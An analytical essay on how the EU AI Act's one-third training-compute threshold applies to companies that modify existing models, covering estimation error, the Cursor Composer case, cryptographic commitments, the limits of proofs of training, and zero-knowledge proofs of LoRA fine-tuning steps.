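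|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 5 to 15 billion | The same range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days | A range in months | Nothing |
| Models that this one modifies | Names | Names | Names |

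Providers give their customers the information in the last column without being asked. The authorities receive their information only when the AI Office requests it, and a request may cover only what the task strictly requires.

A compute figure rounded to an order of magnitude is too imprecise to check a ratio. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a national authority would see 10^23 or 10^24, depending on how the provider rounds, so it would put the threshold at 3.3 × 10^22 or 3.3 × 10^23. Only the AI Office can get a precise enough figure, and it must keep that figure confidential.

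A modifier can still ask the original provider for the original model's compute figure. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* foresees requests from downstream companies for documentation "or other necessary information". A modifier could argue that it needs the figure to find out whether it is a provider itself, but it is unclear whether a signatory would have to disclose it.

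Many models may have no completed form. The open-source exemption from the documentation duties covers many of the models that other companies can most easily modify. For models on the market before August 2025, the European Commission also gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Estimating it from outside

If the weights are public, anyone can count the parameters. The number of training tokens has to come from the developer, usually through a technical report or a model card. In the running example, those two numbers give a training compute of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI keeps a database of models with their training compute, so an estimate may already be available.

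Outside estimates of the original model's compute are often incomplete, since a developer may publish the number of tokens in its main pre-training run but say little about the reinforcement learning that followed. The omission makes the original look smaller and the threshold lower, so the error can only count against the modifier. A modifier can therefore show that it is below the threshold with an upper limit on its own compute and a lower limit on the original's, without exact figures for either. If the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model had disclosed only that it used more than 10 trillion tokens, the original would have taken at least 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and a modifier that used less than 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP would be below the threshold.

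If the modifier has no information from which to estimate the original model's compute, the fallback threshold applies. In the running example, the limit drops from 2.4 × 10^23 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 0.7 trillion tokens of full fine-tuning, or 19,000 H100-hours at 50 per cent utilisation. At two dollars per H100-hour, the modifier would reach the limit after spending less than $40,000 on computing, instead of about $270,000. Even the vague statement about 10 trillion tokens would raise the limit to almost five times the fallback.

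A modifier near the threshold therefore has a reason to accept a high estimate of the original compute with little scrutiny, so an auditor should check the source of that estimate as carefully as the modifier's own records.

### How far off the ratio can be

The Commission's 30 per cent margin applies to each figure separately. Suppose the modifier reports 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP and the original provider reports 7.2 × 10^23, which makes the reported ratio exactly one third. The true ratio could then be as low as

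(0.7 × 2.4) / (1.3 × 7.2) ≈ 0.18

or as high as

(1.3 × 2.4) / (0.7 × 7.2) ≈ 0.62

To be safe even in the worst case, a modifier would have to report no more than 18 per cent of the original model's reported compute. In the running example, that is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2.7 trillion tokens.

In the worst case, one figure is too high and the other too low. This is less likely if one person estimates both by the same method. For example, if the modifier uses 6PD for both training runs and the texts are of similar length, the formula omits about the same share of attention compute each time, so the omissions cancel. The errors need not cancel if the original provider worked from chip-hours and the modifier from tokens.

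The margin is meant for honest uncertainty, and the reported figure still has to be the modifier's best judgement. A modifier that believes it used 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP and reports 2.3 × 10^23 is within the margin but hasn't given its best judgement. Without seeing the calculation behind the figure, an outsider cannot tell this from an innocent error.

In its April 2025 consultation, the European Commission was stricter about approximations and presumed them valid if they changed the result by less than 5 per cent. If the compute figures for the original model and the modification were both off by that much, the true value of a reported one-third ratio could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.37.

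### Cursor's Composer models

The Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion. Eight months after it published the guidelines, a company described a modification that appears to exceed the threshold many times over.

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer intercepted the editor's network traffic and found the name of the underlying model, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot confirmed this in a post reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), calling the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 as the base. Cursor continued pre-training the model on mostly code,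 then used reinforcement learning, which updated all the weights.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) attributes the compute figure to Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, who said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. If so, the modification took three times the original model's compute, or nine times the threshold. The next version, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi weights. On its product page, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company puts its own share of the compute at 85 per cent. That is 5.7 times the original, or seventeen times the threshold.

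Both shares are self-reported, and outsiders cannot check them. The main text of the technical report contains no total in tokens or FLOP, and DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. Dataconomy quotes Robinson as saying that "1/4 of the compute spent on the final model came from the base". He may have meant FLOP, chip-hours or money, and he may have included rollouts, which may not count if the original is an ordinary model.

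These doubts hardly affect whether Composer 2 meets the one-third threshold. Even if only a ninth of Cursor's share of the model's compute counted as modification compute, the ratio would still reach a third. If Cursor's compute were 30 per cent lower and the original model's 30 per cent higher, the ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.6.

The original model's absolute compute is harder to determine. NVIDIA lists about 15 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters, which comes to 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. But Moonshot used those tokens to continue training an earlier model of its own, Kimi-K2-Base. Since the Commission treats everything one provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, the earlier run should count too. If the earlier run was about as long, the total is 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the estimate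 based on the 15 trillion tokens alone.

Kimi K2.5 is below the systemic-risk level of 10^25 FLOP on either estimate, but Composer 2 is above it. With three times as much compute added, Composer 2's cumulative total would be between 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming Robinson meant FLOP and counted the base in the same way.

Cursor might argue that Composer is not a general-purpose model because the company specialised it entirely in coding. The April 2025 consultation offered some support for this, with an example of a model trained only on code, whose developer might rebut the presumption that it was general-purpose. But the final guidelines omit that example, and Composer started from a model with much broader training.

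### Proving the inequality without disclosing the figures

A company below the threshold may want to show this to customers or investors without publishing its training compute, and the original provider may also want to keep its own figure secret. In principle, the company could use cryptography to show that it is below the threshold without revealing either figure. Let C_o be the original compute and C_m the modification compute.

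1. When the original provider releases the model, it publishes a signed commitment to C_o, together with a hash of the weights to show which model it means.
2. The modifier publishes a commitment to C_m.
3. Anyone can combine the two into a commitment to C_o − 3C_m.
4. The modifier proves in zero knowledge that this hidden difference is not negative.

Ordinary hashes do not allow the third step. It needs a type of commitment that preserves addition, such as a Pedersen commitment, which hides a number x as g^x × h^r. Here g and h are fixed public values, and r is a random number that the committing party keeps secret. Dividing the first commitment by the cube of the second gives

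g^(C_o − 3C_m) × h^(r_o − 3r_m)

which is itself a commitment to the difference. In units of 10^18 FLOP, the original in the running example is 720,000. If the modifier used 200,000, the difference is 120,000.

The exponents wrap around at a very large prime, so a small negative number looks the same as an enormous positive one. In the fourth step, the modifier therefore proves that the difference lies in a limited range, say between 0 and 2^40. C_o and C_m need similar range proofs, because otherwise someone could commit to a number that wraps around when multiplied by three.

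The modifier must know C_o and the provider's random number to produce the proof for the difference. The provider can share them in confidence. If it won't, the two companies can compute the proof jointly, each entering its own secrets, though this is more complicated.

The components are standard, and proofs about a few numbers take little compute. It is unclear whether anyone has combined them for the one-third threshold, and the guidelines do not provide for such a proof. The closest entry on the documentation form is for evidence of the model's authenticity, where a provider can give a hash of the model files. The hash would help identify the original model but would not commit the provider to a compute figure.

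The modifier can also build the error margin into the statement it proves. If it proves that 7C_o − 39C_m is not negative, the committed C_m is at most 18 per cent of the committed C_o, and the true ratio is below a third even if both figures are off by 30 per cent in the unfavourable direction.

Neither version shows that the committed numbers are true. The original provider may prefer a high figure, which gives its customers more room to modify the model, or a low one, which keeps the model's reported compute below 10^25 FLOP. But committing at release prevents it from adjusting the figure later for a favoured customer. If the modifier's compute is already public, the proof also reveals that the original model took at least three times as much.

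The AI Office has little need for any of this, because it can request the original model's compute figure, receive the modifier's figure in confidence, and calculate the ratio itself.

### Several modifications in a row

Suppose three companies modify the 8-billion-parameter model in turn, each building on the weights the previous one released and using just under a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission sets no rule for such chains, so the limit for the second and third companies depends on what "original model" means. If it means the model each company received, including all earlier training, the limit rises with each modification.

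| Modifier | Compute in the model it receives | Its limit | Total added so far, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 33% |
| Second | 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 78% |
| Third | 1.28 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 137% |

If "original model" always means the first model, each company may add 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the three together double the original compute. Either way, none of them meets the indicative criterion, although a single company doing the same work would have met it at the start of the second stage.

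The abandoned April 2025 rule, which added modification compute to the original model's compute, would have caught some chains of modifications at the systemic-risk level. If two modifiers each add 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the second brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, although it adds only 16 per cent to the compute of the model it received.

One company can also modify a model many times. Cursor trains Composer on users' interactions and releases an improved version several times a day. No single update would use close to a third of the original compute. The Commission does not explicitly say whether to count such updates together, but the sensible reading is that everything a company does to the weights it received counts as one modification. Otherwise, the company could avoid the threshold by saving the weights more often.

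A cumulative count across companies would need a fixed starting point, most naturally the last model whose developer counted as its provider. Each later modifier would record a hash of the weights it received, a hash of the weights it released and the compute it used in between. The hashes would link the records, so a missing record would show up as a gap. Providers that use the form must name the models they modified, but modifiers below the threshold don't have to fill it in, so the count would lack records from the companies it was meant to cover.

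Pedersen commitments would suit such a chain because they can be added together. If the earlier companies cooperated, the last company could prove that C_o − 3(C_1 + C_2 + C_3) is not negative without making anyone's figure public.

Deciding who should bear the duties is harder. If the first two modifiers used 32 per cent between them, a third modifier would become a provider by adding 2 per cent. For an ordinary model, that modifier's duties would cover only its own small change, so most of the new training would remain undocumented. Exempting small additions would avoid this unfairness, but a long chain of them could then go without any duties.

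Chains of independent companies are probably not an urgent problem. The chain in the table involves about 20 trillion tokens of further training on a model that was originally trained on 15 trillion, and unrelated companies have little reason to do that much training one after another. A company is more likely to split one project among its subsidiaries or contractors. The Commission already covers some of these cases by treating a company as the provider if it has a model developed on its behalf and places it on the market. An auditor could apply the same principle to modifications and add the contractors' compute to the company's own.

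## Why a proof of training does not by itself prove a compute limit

A modifier can prove that the compute figure it has committed to is below a third of the original model's, but this doesn't show that the figure is accurate. To support the figure, the modifier could add a proof of training, which shows that a particular series of training steps leads from one set of weights to another. This establishes that those steps can produce the model, but not whether the modifier did additional work that put its total compute over the one-third threshold.

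### What the proof states and what the rule asks

Let W0 be the weights at the start of a fine-tuning stage and W1 the weights at the end. The modifier publishes a commitment to each and proves this statement:

*There are batches of data B1, B2, …, BT such that T training steps on them, starting from W0, produce W1.*

Cryptographers define proofs of training in much the same way whatever the type of model. In *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers models made of decision trees, anyone who passes the check must know a dataset and a model that the training algorithm produces from it. For language models, an accepted proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) means that some set of batches and intermediate results satisfies the declared training program. The proof fails if the developer skips or reorders updates within that program.

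The legal rule concerns a total. Let C_o be the original model's training compute, R the compute of the recorded steps, and X the off-record compute, meaning work that counts towards the legal figure but lies outside the proved run. The modifier stays within the threshold if

R + X ≤ C_o / 3

The proof can establish R. If each of the T steps takes c FLOP, then R = T × c. The proof does not determine X, and since X cannot be negative, the verifier learns only that the total is at least R. This is a lower bound on the modification compute, but the modifier needs an upper bound.

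Some proofs in this field do not even settle R. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for language models, the verifier sees the architecture, the training objective, a set of evaluation texts, a commitment to the weights and a claimed score. The proof confirms that the committed weights achieve the score on those texts, but a model could reach the same score after a thousand training steps or a million.

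### A valid record of a short run

In the running example, the original model has 8 billion parameters and the threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose that each training step uses 4 million tokens. One step of full fine-tuning then takes

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^6) = 1.92 × 10^17 FLOP

and the modifier reaches the threshold after 1.25 million steps. It trains the model for 1,125,000 steps, saves the weights, trains for another 150,000 steps some months later and releases the result. It then proves the second run.

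| Run | Steps | Tokens | FLOP | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, unrecorded | 1,125,000 | 4.5 trillion | 2.16 × 10^23 | 30% |
| Second, proved | 150,000 | 0.6 trillion | 0.29 × 10^23 | 4% |
| Both | 1,275,000 | 5.1 trillion | 2.45 × 10^23 | 34% |

Everything in the proof is true, including all 150,000 steps and the match between both commitments and their weights. A verifier who concludes that the modifier used 4 per cent of the original compute has assumed that W0 is the original model, but W0 is a model that the modifier had already trained heavily. Comparing W0 with a hash of the original release would reveal the mistake. But compute can also contribute to the final weights in ways that this comparison would not detect.

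### Work outside the record

Off-record compute can enter a model through its starting weights, its training data or a merge with other weights. The European Commission treats these cases differently, and its treatment also depends on whether the original model is a systemic-risk model.

| Work outside the record | Systemic-risk original | Ordinary original |
|---|---|---|
| The modifier's earlier run, whose weights it trains further | Counts | Counts |
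| Training another model that then writes the training data | Does not count | Does not count |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Probably does not count |
| The modifier's own parallel run, later merged in | Counts | Probably counts |

The problem with starting weights also arises in disputes over who owns a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a thief who trains a stolen model for a few more steps, records those steps correctly and claims that the starting weights were a lucky random draw. The paper proposes a "chain of trust", in which anyone who starts from existing weights must also supply a proof for those weights, and so on back to the beginning. For the one-third threshold, the chain would only need to go back to the original model's release, because the modifier does not have to account for what the original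 provider did.

If the individual checks are statistical, a long chain of proofs is likely to fail even when every proof in it is honest. Jia and colleagues calculate the chance that a whole chain passes by multiplying the chances that each proof passes. If an honest proof passes 99 per cent of the time, a chain of 300 passes only about 5 per cent of the time. Cursor, which updates its Composer models several times a day, could produce a chain of that length in a few months. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because a verifier accepts every correct one.

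Training data present a harder problem, because a proof of training takes the dataset as given. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that someone has already authenticated the dataset, and its threat model excludes attacks in which the prover freely chooses or forges it. Even a genuine dataset is not enough to verify a compute limit, because the commitment fixes the text but does not record its origin. It cannot show whether the modifier downloaded a trillion tokens or used compute to generate ten trillion and kept the best tenth.

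If a model of the same size as the original generated the ten trillion tokens, generation took 20 FLOP per parameter for each token kept and training took 6, so the training record covers only 6/26, or 23 per cent, of the total compute. When the original is a systemic-risk model, the compute used for generation counts too. A training run proved to have used 8 per cent of the original model's compute would then correspond to a true total of about 35 per cent.

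The modifier may also have trained the model that generated the training data. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a parent model in distillation, so an earlier run counts if the modifier trained the resulting weights further, but not if it used them only to generate examples for training a fresh copy of the original model. The finished model may have learned much the same things either way. A verifier who sees only the last run cannot tell which of these happened, or whether there was an earlier run.

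When a modifier merges models, a proof of training may not cover the compute used to produce all the merged weights. Suppose a modifier trains four copies of the 8-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens each and averages their weights. Each run takes about 9 per cent of the original compute, and together they take 37 per cent. A proof can confirm that one run and the averaging were done correctly without covering the other three runs. If the original is an ordinary model, those three runs probably count too, since the modifier trained the copies itself and their updates end up in the final weights.

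A complete record therefore does not have to cover everything the modifier's chips did. It can leave out evaluations and failed experiments, as long as the verifier has some reason to believe that is what the omitted work was.

### Proof-of-learning and the reversed incentive

Most research on proving training began with a developer who wants credit for training a model. Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning so that a model's owner can show that it did the training if someone else claims the model, and so that a company that outsources training to untrusted computers can check that they did what it asked.

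In proof-of-learning, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier reruns selected stretches of training and compares the results with the saved weights, allowing for small differences between chips. The method was inspired by proof-of-work, which Bitcoin miners use to show that they have used computing power. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes proof-of-learning as evidence that someone "has spent the effort" to train a model.

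The security requirement follows from that purpose. Jia and colleagues ask that, on average, faking a proof should cost at least as much as honest training:

E[C_honest] ≤ E[C_fake]

Dishonest spoofing is defined as a strategy that takes less computation than the honest prover used. The modifier in the example ran 1,275,000 training steps but proved only 150,000. Because it used far more computation than its proof claims, it is not a spoofer under this definition, and even a scheme that rejected every dishonest spoofer could still accept its record.

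A downstream developer near the compute threshold benefits from understating its training, but the published attacks on proof-of-learning mainly help people overstate theirs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) distinguishes between data subtraction, where a developer claims to have trained on more data than it did, and data addition, where it trains on extra data that it does not report. Only data addition matters for checking an upper limit, and it is harder to catch because verifiers cannot test a model for traces of data they have never seen.

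*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) sets out the formal test for a proof-of-learning log, which requires each set of weights to lie within a fixed tolerance of what the training rule produces from the previous set and its batch. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that many different sequences can pass this test for the same starting and final weights, so a valid sequence is not necessarily the one the modifier followed. Choi and colleagues also address this weakness in the words "there are batches".

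Choi and colleagues therefore require uniqueness, meaning that the developer cannot find a second dataset that would produce the same final weights through honest training, even with a large amount of time to search. They also require faithfulness, meaning that the verifier can detect saved weights that did not come from training on the reported data. If a protocol met both requirements, the developer could not pass off a short invented training history as the real one. But the developer could still have used compute to produce the data, because the protocol checks which data went into the model, not how they were made.

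The lower bound that a training proof provides is enough for the ratio's denominator, the compute used to train the original model. If the original provider proved that it had performed at least 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training, any modifier that used less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP would be below the threshold, however much more training the provider had done. The risk here is that the provider overstates its compute, which proof-of-learning is designed to detect. But only the original provider has the records needed for the proof, and it has no obvious reason to produce one.

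### Legal remedies for compute that thresholds miss

Some compute is missing from the total because the law does not count it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to make a model more capable with less countable training compute. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines and mainly concerns the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in US Executive Order 14110, which a later order revoked in January 2025.

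A developer with a model just below a compute threshold could fine-tune it instead of training a new one, and under the American order it was unclear whether the extra compute counted towards the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They do not want to count all fine-tuning, because it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the pre-training compute and is too common to track. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone.

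The figure comes from research on how a language model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls as training compute grows. Pistillo and Villalobos take the loss to be proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, and its random variation to be about 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of a real improvement, they look for a fall of 2 per cent, which requires compute to grow by a factor of

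0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15. In the running example, their threshold would be 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2.25 trillion tokens, less than half the Commission's. By the same formula, an increase of a third lowers the loss by about 4 per cent.

This is more of a derivation than the Commission gives for its fraction, but it has weak points. The formula describes models trained from scratch with a good balance of size and data, whereas a modifier usually trains a model of fixed size on a different kind of text. A measurable fall in loss is also not the same as a new capability, although Pistillo and Villalobos treat it as a sign of one. They acknowledge in a footnote that one fine-tuning method greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute.

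The second technique is reuse, which includes distillation. Kickstarting and reincarnation are related methods in which a new system learns partly from systems that developers have already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the necessary compute by up to about ten times, though the results they cite vary widely, from 60 per cent less compute in one comparison of distilled models to fifty times less in another case. They suggest two remedies:

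- The new model falls under the rules whenever the model it learned from was above the threshold, even if the developer never released that older model.
- The threshold itself drops in line with the saving, which for the AI Act would mean 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25.

The third technique is model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. This saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the European threshold for such models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP or, more cautiously, to 2 × 10^24. They also consider inference, the running of a finished model. Letting a model compute for longer on each request can replace some training, so they would convert unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total.

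The guidelines adopted little of this. They exclude the training of parent models, set no lower threshold for reuse or expansion, and count inference only where it contributes to training, as in generating private data. Even with better proofs, a modifier could therefore disclose every operation it performed and still benefit from compute that the law does not count.

The remedies would also make verification harder. If the threshold drops by a factor of ten when a developer has used distillation, the regulator has to find out whether the developer used it. If a 15 per cent line applies in the aggregate, the regulator needs a list of all earlier fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos recognise part of the problem. They write that whether a developer could keep a large teacher model in-house and sell only its student depends on how thoroughly the authorities verify compute reports and look for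 unreleased models.

### The two conditions for an upper bound

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews the compute rules of the European Union and the United States, along with the United Kingdom's voluntary approach, and finds no independent technical means of verifying that reported figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed the relevant runs. Those are separate gaps, and a modifier that wants to prove an upper limit has to close both:

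1. **A correct count.** The modifier shows how much compute the recorded run took.
2. **A complete record.** The modifier gives evidence that countable work outside the record did not exceed a known amount.

To meet the first condition, the proof must establish the number of training steps, the number of tokens in each batch, the model's architecture, and whether the modifier trained all the weights or used LoRA. For long texts, it must also count the compute used by attention. These are all facts about a computation that the modifier can exhibit, so they can in principle be proved mathematically.

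To prove that it stayed within a compute limit, a modifier has to show that it did no training beyond the runs it disclosed. The weights do not record how many training steps produced them, so the same file could result from a short or a long training history. The modifier can prove that a run took place by providing its training record, but that record cannot rule out other runs. Evidence that there were none has to come from elsewhere, such as what is known about the machines the modifier had access to and what they were running at the time.

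That evidence has to show that X is smaller than the gap between R and the threshold, but it does not have to exclude every unrecorded operation. The gap varies by modifier. In the running example, a modifier that proves a run on 0.6 trillion tokens and starts from the original weights has a gap of 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Filling it with hidden work would take at least 59,000 hours on an H100 chip at its peak 16-bit speed, which is hard to overlook. A modifier that proves a run on 4.5 trillion tokens has a gap of only 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 6,700 hours. At two dollars an hour, that much hidden work would cost roughly $13,000, compared with about $121,000 for the recorded run at the same speed. Companies close to the threshold have the most reason to prove that they are below it, and they need the strongest evidence that they have left nothing out.

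Zero-knowledge proofs and sampled training records mainly help with the first condition. Attested hardware and cloud records help more with the second, provided they cover all the machines the modifier used.

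## Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning steps

A fine-tuning run repeats the same calculation, called a training step, thousands or millions of times. If a modifier can prove one step without revealing its data or weights, it can in principle prove them all, and the compute of the recorded run can then be calculated from the number of proved steps. Cryptographers have built systems that prove LoRA fine-tuning steps in this way for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Proving a step takes hundreds of times longer than running it. This overhead matters little for small runs but a great deal for runs near the one-third threshold.

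### Commitments and whole numbers

The modifier first commits to the weights and the batch of training data. Proof systems use polynomial commitments for this, because checking an ordinary hash means revealing the whole file. The modifier treats a table of numbers as a polynomial and commits to that. Later it can prove the polynomial's value at any single point while keeping everything else hidden.

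Chips train models with floating-point numbers, rounding after every operation, but proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a very large prime. The modifier next has to convert each weight to fixed-point form by multiplying it by a constant and rounding to a whole number. With a constant of 2^14, or 16,384, the number 0.5 becomes 8,192 and 0.25 becomes 4,096. Their product, 33,554,432, has been scaled by the constant twice, so it has to be divided by 16,384 to give 2,048, which represents 0.125. The proof has to cover that division and any rounding as well as the multiplication.

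Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, object that a proof in fixed-point arithmetic verifies a different computation from the one the chips performed. They consider this acceptable for proving a model's answers but not its training, and propose to prove the chips' floating-point operations directly. For a compute figure, the difference matters mainly because a modifier using fixed-point arithmetic has to plan for the proof before training and release the weights that the fixed-point run produces. It cannot train the model in the usual way and prove the run afterwards, because the rounding differs at every step and the fixed-point replay would end at slightly different weights.

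### Sumcheck for matrix products

Most of the computation in a training step is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and a verifier that repeated them all would gain nothing from the proof. The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check the result with very little computation.

The protocol turns each matrix into a polynomial whose variables are the binary digits of the row and column numbers. When every variable is 0 or 1, the polynomial's value is the matching entry of the matrix. It also has values everywhere else, and the polynomials of two different matrices disagree at almost every randomly chosen point. To check that C is the product of A and B, the two parties proceed as follows:

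1. The verifier picks random points u and v for the row and column, and the prover states the value of C(u, v).
2. If the product is right, this value equals the sum of A(u, w) × B(w, v) over all 4,096 values of w, which have 12 binary digits each.
3. In each round, the prover sends a short polynomial g that gives the sum as a function of one of the digits. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the current claim, picks a random number r, and takes g(r) as the new claim.
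4. After 12 rounds, only one value of A and one value of B remain to be checked, and the prover opens both from its commitments.

A prover that starts with a false sum can pass the check only by chance in one of the rounds. VeriLoRA uses a field of about 2^254 numbers, so the probability of this is at most 24 in 2^254. In practice, the prover derives the random numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so the verifier does not need to be present.

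### Lookup tables for everything else

Some operations in a language model are not sums and products. Activation functions transform each number nonlinearly, and the softmax in the attention mechanism uses exponentials to turn a row of scores into proportions that add up to 1. For these operations, both parties agree on a public table of correct inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

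Let s_i be the prover's secret entries, t_j the entries of the table, and m_j the number of times the prover used each table entry. The check is that

Σ 1/(β + s_i) = Σ m_j/(β + t_j)

for a random number β that the verifier chooses. If any secret entry is missing from the table, the two sides almost certainly differ. Both are sums, so the prover can use sumcheck again.

The tables have to stay small. VeriLoRA's tables have 65,536 entries each, far too few to hold every possible input to an exponential. The prover therefore splits the exponent into five digits, looks up the exponential of each and multiplies the results. This works because e^−(a+b) = e^−a × e^−b. Five such tables can cover 2^80 different exponents.

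### The backward pass, the update and the chain of steps

The backward pass consists of the same kinds of operation in reverse order, with the derivative of the activation function in place of the function itself. In LoRA, the model uses W + BA, where W is a frozen matrix and B and A are the thin trainable ones. If G is the error signal for the combined matrix, the gradients are

G × Aᵀ for B, and Bᵀ × G for A

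where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The update then subtracts a small multiple of each gradient from B and A. All of this is matrix arithmetic that sumcheck can handle.

To join steps into a fine-tuning stage, the prover uses the commitment to the weights after one step as the starting commitment of the next. A verifier can check each step's proof and confirm that the commitments match, but a million steps would require checking a million proofs. Recursion reduces these to one proof. The prover generates a proof that it has correctly checked two others, then combines the resulting proofs in pairs until one is left. Ten thousand steps take 14 rounds of pairing, and the final proof is about as quick to check as the proof of a single step.

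### Reading the compute off the shape of the calculation

Nothing in this procedure measures FLOP. The verifier works them out from facts that the statement makes public, namely the model's architecture, the LoRA rank, the number of tokens in each step and the number of steps. For low-rank LoRA on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens per step, each step takes about

4 × (1.3 × 10^10) × 2,048 ≈ 1.06 × 10^14 FLOP

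and the recorded run takes that figure times the number of steps. Chip utilisation, the largest uncertainty in the Commission's hardware-based method, does not enter the calculation. Nor do activations that the training program recomputed to save memory, which the Commission excludes anyway.

The public statement has to include the number of steps, because a recursive proof is about the same size for a thousand steps as for a million, and a verifier can't infer the number from its length. The designer has to add a counter that goes up by one at each step and appears in the final proof. The architecture also has to be public, which would be a problem for a company training a secret model from scratch but not for one fine-tuning a well-known open model.

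### From small networks to VeriLoRA

*VeriLoRA*, by Liao, Wang and colleagues, describes an early system called VeriML, in which the trainer commits to its intermediate states and proves only randomly chosen iterations. This takes less computation than proving the whole run, but VeriML handled only linear and shallow models. zkDL, by Sun and colleagues, later covered the complete forward and backward pass of deep networks. It represents the operations of training as one wide circuit, so that the prover can work on many layers in parallel. *VeriLoRA* reports that zkDL produced a "single-epoch proof" in under a minute for image-recognition networks with tens of millions of parameters. An epoch usually means a full pass through the dataset, but *VeriLoRA* also uses the word for a single update, so the proof probably covers one training step.

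Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024), added recursion, which combines sumcheck proofs of individual gradient steps into one short proof covering many steps. Verifying a compute figure requires this feature, but Kaizen too was built for networks of moderate size, much smaller than a modern language model.

VeriLoRA, which Liao and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, extended such proofs to large language models. LoRA made this easier because it leaves most of the weights unchanged. The system proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update of the thin LoRA matrices, while keeping those matrices, the base weights and the training data secret. The researchers tested it on six models from the LLaMA and OPT families, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using one A100 chip with 80 GB of memory and a single training example per step.

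| Model | Training step alone | Proof | Commitments | Verification | Size of commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.89 s | 122 s | 156 s | 1.87 s | 136 MB |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1.12 s | 122 to 249 s | 232 s | 2.23 s | 183 MB |
| OPT 13B | Not reported | 249 s | 554 s | 3.73 s | 233 MB |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put VeriLoRA at about 250 seconds per step for OPT-13B, which matches the original figure of 249.38. That figure excludes the time needed to make the commitments, which is more than twice as long. How much this adds depends on how often the prover has to make them. In the conference paper, Liao and colleagues say that the commitments cover the model's weights. Most of these are frozen, so the prover could commit to them once and reuse the result. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper with the same timings, says instead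 that the commitments cover "all relevant intermediate computations". Those change at every step, and in that case a step would take about 800 seconds.

The published times also do not support the overhead that Liao and colleagues state. They describe their system as roughly a thousand times slower than training without proofs, but their times for the 3-billion-parameter model are 122 seconds with proofs and 0.89 seconds without. That is a factor of 137, or about 310 with the commitments included. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) repeats the factor of a thousand; Wang was an author of both papers.

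More seriously, Liao and colleagues do not report the length of the training examples, so readers cannot convert seconds per step into seconds per token. The examples may have been short. According to Xia and colleagues, zkLLM, an earlier system whose lookup method VeriLoRA builds on, took 803 seconds to prove just the forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. VeriLoRA proved a forward pass, a backward pass and an update in less than a third of that time, so either its prover is much faster or it had much less text to process. Liao and colleagues also give no size for the proof itself, apart from the commitments.

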